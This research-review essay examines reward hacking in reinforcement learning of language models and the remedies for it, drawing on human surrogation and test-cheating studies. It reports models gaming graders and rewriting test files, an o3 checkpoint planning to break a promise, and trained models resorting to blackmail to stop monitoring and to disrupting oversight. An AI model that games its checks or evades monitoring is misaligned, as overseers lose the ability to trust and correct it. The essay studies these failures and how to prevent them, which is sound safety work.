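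The teacher in this model knows what the school wants and responds to the bonus anyway. People can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it represents, and act as though they were the same. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls this surrogation. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers may come to think that the aim is to raise a survey score. In two experiments, people did this more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

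In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), 80 online workers played the role of managers. Those paid for performance were more prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure of the strategy as if it were the strategy itself, than those on fixed pay. Whether the imaginary company valued control or flexibility made no significant difference, but an experiment with only 80 people in four groups could easily have missed a modest effect.

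Fixed pay does not remove the problem. *Surrogation*, a study presented at a research seminar, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause it. One reason may be that a number is easier to keep in mind than a strategy. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that some brain regions were more active for phrases about measures than for phrases about strategy. The same regions respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones.

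An NZ Herald article on surrogation uses the American bank Wells Fargo as its main example. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many products it sold to each. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The article suggests that they treated the measure as the strategy, but it also mentions sales quotas, bonuses and relentless pressure. These explain the fraud at least as well, because employees who secretly opened accounts presumably knew that the customers had not asked for them.

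People evidently engage in both surrogation and reward-seeking. Surrogation resembles what happened in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong aim. Altering an answer sheet is closer to reward-seeking, because the teacher knows how the score is produced and acts on that knowledge.

The form of the reward also affects how honest people are. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon had people play an anagram game for money. Players made more false claims about their results when they were paid for reaching a target than when pay rose steadily with output or depended on beating others. A pass-or-fail grader in RLVR also gives reward only for reaching a target, although the experiment does not show that models respond the same way.

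### What people have besides the reward

People usually know what a measure is for, and experiments have tested whether involving them more closely in that purpose reduces surrogation, the tendency to treat the measure as if it were the goal. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, managers who helped choose a strategy surrogated less. According to Akinyele's summary of that work, discussing the strategy without choosing it was not necessarily enough. Knowing a measure's purpose therefore seems to be weak protection on its own. Such knowledge also doesn't clearly distinguish people from language models, since the late o3 checkpoint planned to break its promise while recalling that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

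Most people have motives besides reward, such as concern for their pupils or pride in their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model that people are willing to work without a bonus, and Akinyele's result suggests that people focus more on the wider goal when their pay doesn't depend on the measure. Most Chicago teachers may have stayed honest out of conscience, but the figures would be the same if they had only feared getting caught.

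People also face social sanctions. Teachers caught altering answers can lose their colleagues' respect as well as their jobs, and Chicago began disciplinary action against a number of teachers and principals after the retests. Jacob and Levitt showed that teachers respond to opportunity and to the stakes, but did not separate the effect of other people's disapproval from the effect of formal punishment.

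Models can attempt a task far more often than people can. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on a trick that fools the grader. A teacher who gives one official test a year for 30 years has about a 3% chance of finding it. A model that makes 10,000 attempts would find it about ten times on average, and training can reinforce it each time. People partly make up for having fewer attempts by planning and by learning from one another. A teacher can think of altering an answer sheet without discovering the trick by chance, and some Texas schools hired outside contractors to help raise their scores. The school studies did not vary the number of attempts, so they cannot show how much of the difference between people and models comes from this factor.

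A brief search found no study that directly compares people and language models by giving them the same tasks with the same loopholes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a public set of such tasks for testing how trained models exploit flaws in their instructions. One task, in which an email assistant can hide a message about its possible replacement, would mean little to a human participant. But experimenters could pay people to solve the set's programming problems under the same flawed scoring, and give some participants many more attempts than others.

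## Whether changes to reinforcement learning fix the problem

Conscience, colleagues and the fear of getting caught restrain most teachers. Developers cannot assume that a model has any equivalent, so they have tried changing how it is trained. Some changes are meant to stop the model from exploiting its reward, and others to make its skills more widely useful. Most of them do not fix the flaws in the reward itself.

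### Staying close to the starting point

The most common protection is the KL penalty in the standard objective. In practice, the training program subtracts it from the reward for each response:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues, where training without a penalty had made the policy much worse, the best value of $\beta$ raised the true reward slightly, from 16.37 to 16.81.

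Stopping training early may work as well as a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. With either method, developers must also choose a setting, $\beta$ or the stopping point, and they cannot use the proxy score to find the best value.

The KL penalty gives little protection against a cheat that earns full marks. At $\beta = 0.04$, the exact solution of the objective makes a response about 70 billion times as likely, relative to other responses, for each extra point of reward. If the model cannot solve a problem honestly, and the reference model would try a cheat once in a billion attempts, the best policy under the penalty would use that cheat about 99% of the time. Training would have to find the cheat first, so the cheat's rarity protects the model more than the penalty does. When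 a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, even a strict KL limit may not stop a useless policy from earning an enormous score.

### Penalising where behaviour leads

An agent that acts over many steps can reach a very abnormal state through a series of nearly normal actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated diabetes patient. Their proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less of it. Each dose is similar to one from the starting policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

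They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often a policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence is much harsher than KL on behaviour that used to be rare. When a situation becomes 100 times as common, it contributes about 4.6 to the average in the KL formula and 99 to the average in the chi-squared one. No one can calculate these ratios directly for a complicated environment, so a second network estimates them by learning to tell the current policy's behaviour from the starting policy's.

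The table gives the true reward in three simulations. Higher is better, so the best numbers are those nearest zero.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
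| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulation, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. The proxy reward in the pandemic simulation leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour can't give the policy information about a cost missing from the reward.

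For a chatbot that writes one response and stops, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising the choice of response. The only remaining change is from KL to chi-squared divergence, which raised the true reward from 16.81 to 16.94. The method should matter more for agents, which now do much of their work over many steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues picked the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a developer does not have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* avoids this by preparing for the worst. Its method considers every possible true reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the starting policy, and trains the policy to do well under the least favourable one. With the proxy $\tilde{R}$ rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this amounts to

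$$\max_\pi \; r\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

This expression also gives a guaranteed minimum for the true improvement, in standard deviations. In the best-of-1,000 example, a one-standard-deviation shift in the proxy score guarantees a true gain of about 0.11, compared with 0.10 under the older formula. The guarantee is small because it has to hold for every possible flaw.

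The method also needs a value for $r$, but nobody can measure the correlation with an unknown objective. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also found that the earlier work had trained the network that estimates the ratios too little, so policies still reached situations that the starting policy never visited. Training the network for longer made the older method more robust.

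### Combining reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. A cautious trainer can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i(x,y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_{\text{cautious}} = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

For example, if five models score a strange response 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 9, the average is 2.2 but the minimum is 0.4.

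Coste and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a version of Gao's experiment with some deliberately wrong labels. The cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. They reduced it in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

The defence fails when all the models make the same mistake. Five reward models trained on comparisons by labellers who like long answers will all overrate long answers, so the lowest of their scores will still be too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found such shared errors. Ensembles of separately pre-trained reward models worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all the models shared. An ensemble of this kind improved the true reward only slightly in the RLHF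 test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

### Judging what the policy does now

A more direct remedy is to correct the reward model where the policy is exploiting it, using new ratings of the policy's responses. Optimisation makes the reward model's mistakes easier to find, because the responses it overrates become more common. In the earlier example, the overrated type of response rose from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of the output, so a rater who looked at 100 of the new policy's responses would see about 69 examples of the fault and could mark them down.

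In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of agents playing video games. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round of new labels, although each round brought a smaller improvement than the last.

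Dann and colleagues turn this idea into a game for training simulators. One player looks for the policy whose results in the simulator differ most from its results in reality. The other collects real data from the situations that policy leads to and uses it to correct the simulator. The researchers prove that this process converges instead of continually finding new errors. In simple control tasks, it reduced the simulator's error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the policy. They argue that the same approach applies to reward models, but a simulator's mistakes are easier to correct because its predictions can be checked against what actually happens next.

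A reward model learns only from judges' opinions. If the judges cannot tell that a program is wrong, asking them again adds another label in its favour. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. New judgements do improve the reward model, but only as far as the judges can tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Rewarding a step before its result

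Some exploits take several steps to set up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end strengthens everything that led to it, including the setting up. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removes that connection. Its name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Let $r_k$ be the reward at step $k$ and $a_t$ an overseer's opinion of whether the action at step $t$ is a good idea. The two methods reinforce an action according to

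$$G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + a_t$$

Under MONA, the policy can still make long-term plans, but only because the overseer looks ahead and approves of the first steps. The policy gets no credit for a plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

In one experiment, a language model wrote the tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, because these led to a reward at the next step. MONA did not, because the overseer judged the tests as soon as the model had written them.

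MONA cannot stop an exploit that fits within a single step, such as a persuasive but false answer. Reinforcement learning is useful because a policy can discover strategies its trainers would not have thought of, and MONA gives up much of that benefit. AlphaZero, for example, would have learned less if a human player had needed to approve each move. MONA also replaces one proxy with another, an overseer's prediction of how useful each step will be, and that prediction has its own errors.

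### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else a model learns from cheating in training, rather than to prevent the cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programming solutions with the expected answers written into them. In the inoculated version, each training prompt asked for such a solution, with wording such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The researchers left this instruction out when testing the model.

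The inoculated model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned to write valid code and follow a format, while the instruction accounted for the cheating. Because the prompt already asks for the bad behaviour, training doesn't have to change the model's default behaviour as much. Prompts that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that adding a single system prompt could limit the side effects of fine-tuning.

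The technique is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had done. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, and it soon cheated in nearly every attempt. They then measured broader misconduct, such as blackmail to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague, on a combined scale from 0 to 1:

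| Training | Combined misconduct score |
|---|---|
| Cheating, no inoculation | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Cheating, with an inoculating prompt | about the same as for models that never learned to cheat |
| Cheating, after reading documents that approve of it | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The last row shows a test of whether developers could inoculate a model once, before training. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had not been trained on the documents. The documents alone had already made the model more willing to disrupt monitoring, which explains part of the difference.

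Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, with which the model had no existing association, the trained model did adopt those opinions. The result also bears on the opposed-beliefs experiment with o3, which relied on similar documents, because a model can express an invented belief convincingly and still generalise as if it did not hold it.

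Inoculation has not worked for everyone. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their own replication.

Even where inoculation works, it depends on the model distinguishing training from normal use. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of responses when asked its name in the format used for those answers. When training included the inoculating prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model almost never said this in normal use. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led the model to adopt the Hitler character in a substantial share of responses.

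Reinforcement learning may suffer less from this problem, because the model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions with the inoculating prompt. The model gave harmful answers about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculating one led to harmful answers only if the model had trained on another model's responses. But training Qwen3-32B on its own responses brought no such benefit.

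Several variants are meant to separate the two situations more cleanly. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves a small set of clean examples without the instruction, so that the model also sees the wanted skill on its own. This reduced the bad behaviour and preserved more of the skill than ordinary inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights that bring out the bad behaviour during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training task with the kind of evaluation it will receive, in the hope that the model behaves well under stricter evaluation than is practical in training. So far it has been tested in only two small trials.

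None of these methods improves the grader. An inoculated model still learns to cheat during training, and Jose and Stastny note that the prompt can speed this up. One of their prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. This prompt may protect the model's character while giving it more practice at working out what a grader rewards, and their misconduct tests would not detect that extra practice.

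Fixing the tests is safer where possible. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes and trained the model on the same problems, its misconduct did not increase. Developers also need to keep cheats out of earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle and a file of tests that the models could rewrite. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that passed the tests, which does not remove cheats designed to pass them.

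### Rewards for intermediate steps

Other remedies address narrow and inefficient learning. One is a process reward, which scores each step of an attempt, because a single verdict on a long attempt does not show which steps were good. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematical solutions, then trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers alone. Each model picked the best of 100 solutions to each of 224 recent exam questions, including some in physics and chemistry, subjects that were not in its training. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Judgement of individual steps therefore carried over to new subjects, though the researchers used it to select solutions, not to train a policy.

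If each step is rewarded for looking good, a policy can exploit the reward by writing many such steps. One way to prevent this is to reward each step only for the change in the estimated chance of success. If the estimate rises from 30% to 50%, falls to 20% after a mistake and ends at 100% with a correct answer, the rewards are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.8. They sum to 0.7, the final estimate minus the starting one, so extra steps add nothing to the total unless they change the outcome. This method needs a value function to estimate the chance of success, which has been difficult for language models to learn.

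*VinePPO* (2024), by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed by generating several endings and counting how many are right, instead of using a learned value function. The researchers found that learned value functions were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. Their method beat the standard one on mathematics with as few as a ninth of the updates. The method requires restarting an attempt from the middle, which is easy in mathematics but impossible for an election campaign or a court case.

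DeepSeek tried learned process rewards for R1 and abandoned them, partly because the policy exploited them. Clay and colleagues had avoided this by writing an exact reward scheme for a single problem. An accurate value function also avoids this, but it predicts the reward the grader would give, including the grader's mistakes. It helps a policy learn faster, but the policy still learns whatever behaviour the grader rewards.

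### Written feedback and a teacher at every token

A comment such as "this crashes when the list is empty" gives far more information than a failed test. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, people wrote comments on a model's faulty programs. A second model used the comments to revise the programs, and the first model then trained on the revisions that passed the tests. The first model's success rate on simple Python problems rose by 10 percentage points, more than when it trained on programs corrected by people. However, the comments have to be written by someone who understands the fault, and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

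On-policy distillation gives feedback at every token. The student writes a response, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big) \right]$$

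Here $y_{<t}$ is the student's output before token $t$, and $c$ is any extra context given only to the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a stronger model and $c$ is empty. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, and $c$ might be an error message or the record of a long session.

If a student model halfway through a problem is equally likely to multiply or divide, and the teacher model gives multiplying a probability of 95%, that position adds 0.83 to the loss. Positions where the models agree add nothing, so the update concentrates on those where they disagree. With one reward per attempt, all the tokens in a 10,000-token solution get the same advantage, whereas the teacher provides a separate comparison for each token, although most will show little disagreement.

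Alibaba compared the two methods in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters and using only mathematics and programming prompts:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

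Distillation did better in both subjects, including science, which the training did not cover, and it used a tenth of the computing power. The comparison leaves out the computing power spent on the larger teacher model, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning. Like supervised fine-tuning, distillation can pass on an ability with little computing power once some model has it.

Self-distillation uses a copy of the model as the teacher, so it does not need a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) uses it to train on written feedback. After a failed attempt, the method shows the copy the error message and trains the model towards what the copy would have written. Models trained this way learned faster than with RLVR and finished with higher accuracy on science questions, tool use and competitive programming.

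In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel hopes that the same method will let models learn on the job. He stresses that it needs no program to check the result, only a model that learned the right things during the session. One weakness he describes is that once the student makes an error, the rest of its response follows from that error, so the teacher is commenting on text it would never have written. The teacher might solve this by rewriting the response from the error onwards.

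Existing systems that learn from use are much more limited. Patel's example is a feature of the programming tool Cursor that predicts a user's next edit. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all it learns from them is which suggestions people accept. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an assistant will work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the underlying model would absorb what the assistant learned. But thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Distillation removes the grader from each update, but something still has to decide which sessions to learn from, and the student model will pick up the teacher's bad aims along with its skills.

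### Making a new task look familiar

In July 2026, Zhang and Khattab argued that harnesses can divide a new problem into familiar model calls. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested the idea in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using a recursive language model. In this harness, a long document stays in a file, and a main model writes short programs that cut it up, send the pieces to fresh model calls and combine the answers. No single call has to handle an input of unfamiliar length, even if the whole task is far longer than any in training.

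The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, with and without the harness, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and the test documents had 2 to 4 million. Without the harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved less on the long versions. With the harness, test scores followed training scores closely. The method also carried over between subjects. For example, training the model to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

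Those tests kept the structure of the task the same. The results were weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not share it. The table gives average scores:

| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, RL on tailored synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Harness, SFT on tailored synthetic tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

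For the weaker model, combining the harness with short-task training only returned the score to its level with neither. The harness alone greatly improved the stronger model's score, but training on the short tasks added just 2.4 points. Training on a broader set of tasks also transferred weakly.

The large gain in the last row came from practice designed for these benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a suitable strategy and wrote synthetic tasks that needed it. The trained model had therefore already practised the strategies, and only the documents were new, so the gain shows efficient specialised training more than broad transfer. The tasks used made-up content, sometimes with fake answers from the calls, and the resulting model needed only about a third as many turns.

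The researchers also combined four solved tasks into a chain, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. The specialised model completed 55.2% of the chains. After practising handing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. With only advice to do this, and no practice, it completed 47.2%. As in He's experiments with data structures, the model needed separate practice at combining skills.

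A harness might also carry over the wrong strategy. Hurley (2026) tested for this in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* and found that the trained model never combined results in the wrong way more often than the untrained one. One accuracy result seemed to show harm, but the size of that harm varied with the random seed. Hurley also reports that Ben Burtenshaw had reproduced the useful kind of transfer with a smaller model.

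Reinforcement learning may not be the most important part of training here. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced the best score in the table, though with the help of hints from the stronger model. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that a handful of fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcuts taught models to combine operations in small programs, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. He et al., however, had found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on longer problems than models fine-tuned on worked examples, so the choice of examples probably explains some of the disagreement.

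### More tasks and more graders

The simplest response to narrow learning is to train on more kinds of task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained models on six fields, separately and together. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other fields, but improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those directly. They attribute the difference to pre-training, which includes far more of the first three. Varied training therefore seems to help most in fields the model already knows well, and new fields still need tasks of their own.

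Every added task also brings a grader, and van der Weij and colleagues predict that varied training favours reward-seeking. Its advantage over serving the user comes from the graders' errors, and over the 200 batches of the earlier example it depends steeply on how common they are:

| Tasks with a faulty grader | Growth in the odds of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5 times |
| 2% | 55 times |
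| 4% | about 3,000 times |

This toy model assumes that the policy finds every error, so the figures are upper estimates, but it is still useful for comparing the remedies. Repairing tests lowers the error rate directly, as do fresh judgements when the judges can see what went wrong. Combining reward models removes errors that they do not share. KL or occupancy penalties limit how far a policy can move to exploit an error, but do not remove the error. Inoculation changes what the model learns from a successful cheat, but the cheat is still rewarded. Value functions, distillation and harnesses make learning faster or broader, regardless of what the grader rewards.

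The skilled staff who make environments more varied are also needed to make them accurate, so more time on one leaves less for the other. If a laboratory doubles its number of environments and keeps the error rate at 2%, the odds of reward-seeking still grow 55-fold for the same amount of training. If rushing to build them raises the error rate to 4%, the model may learn more skills from the variety but also gain a far stronger incentive to please its graders.
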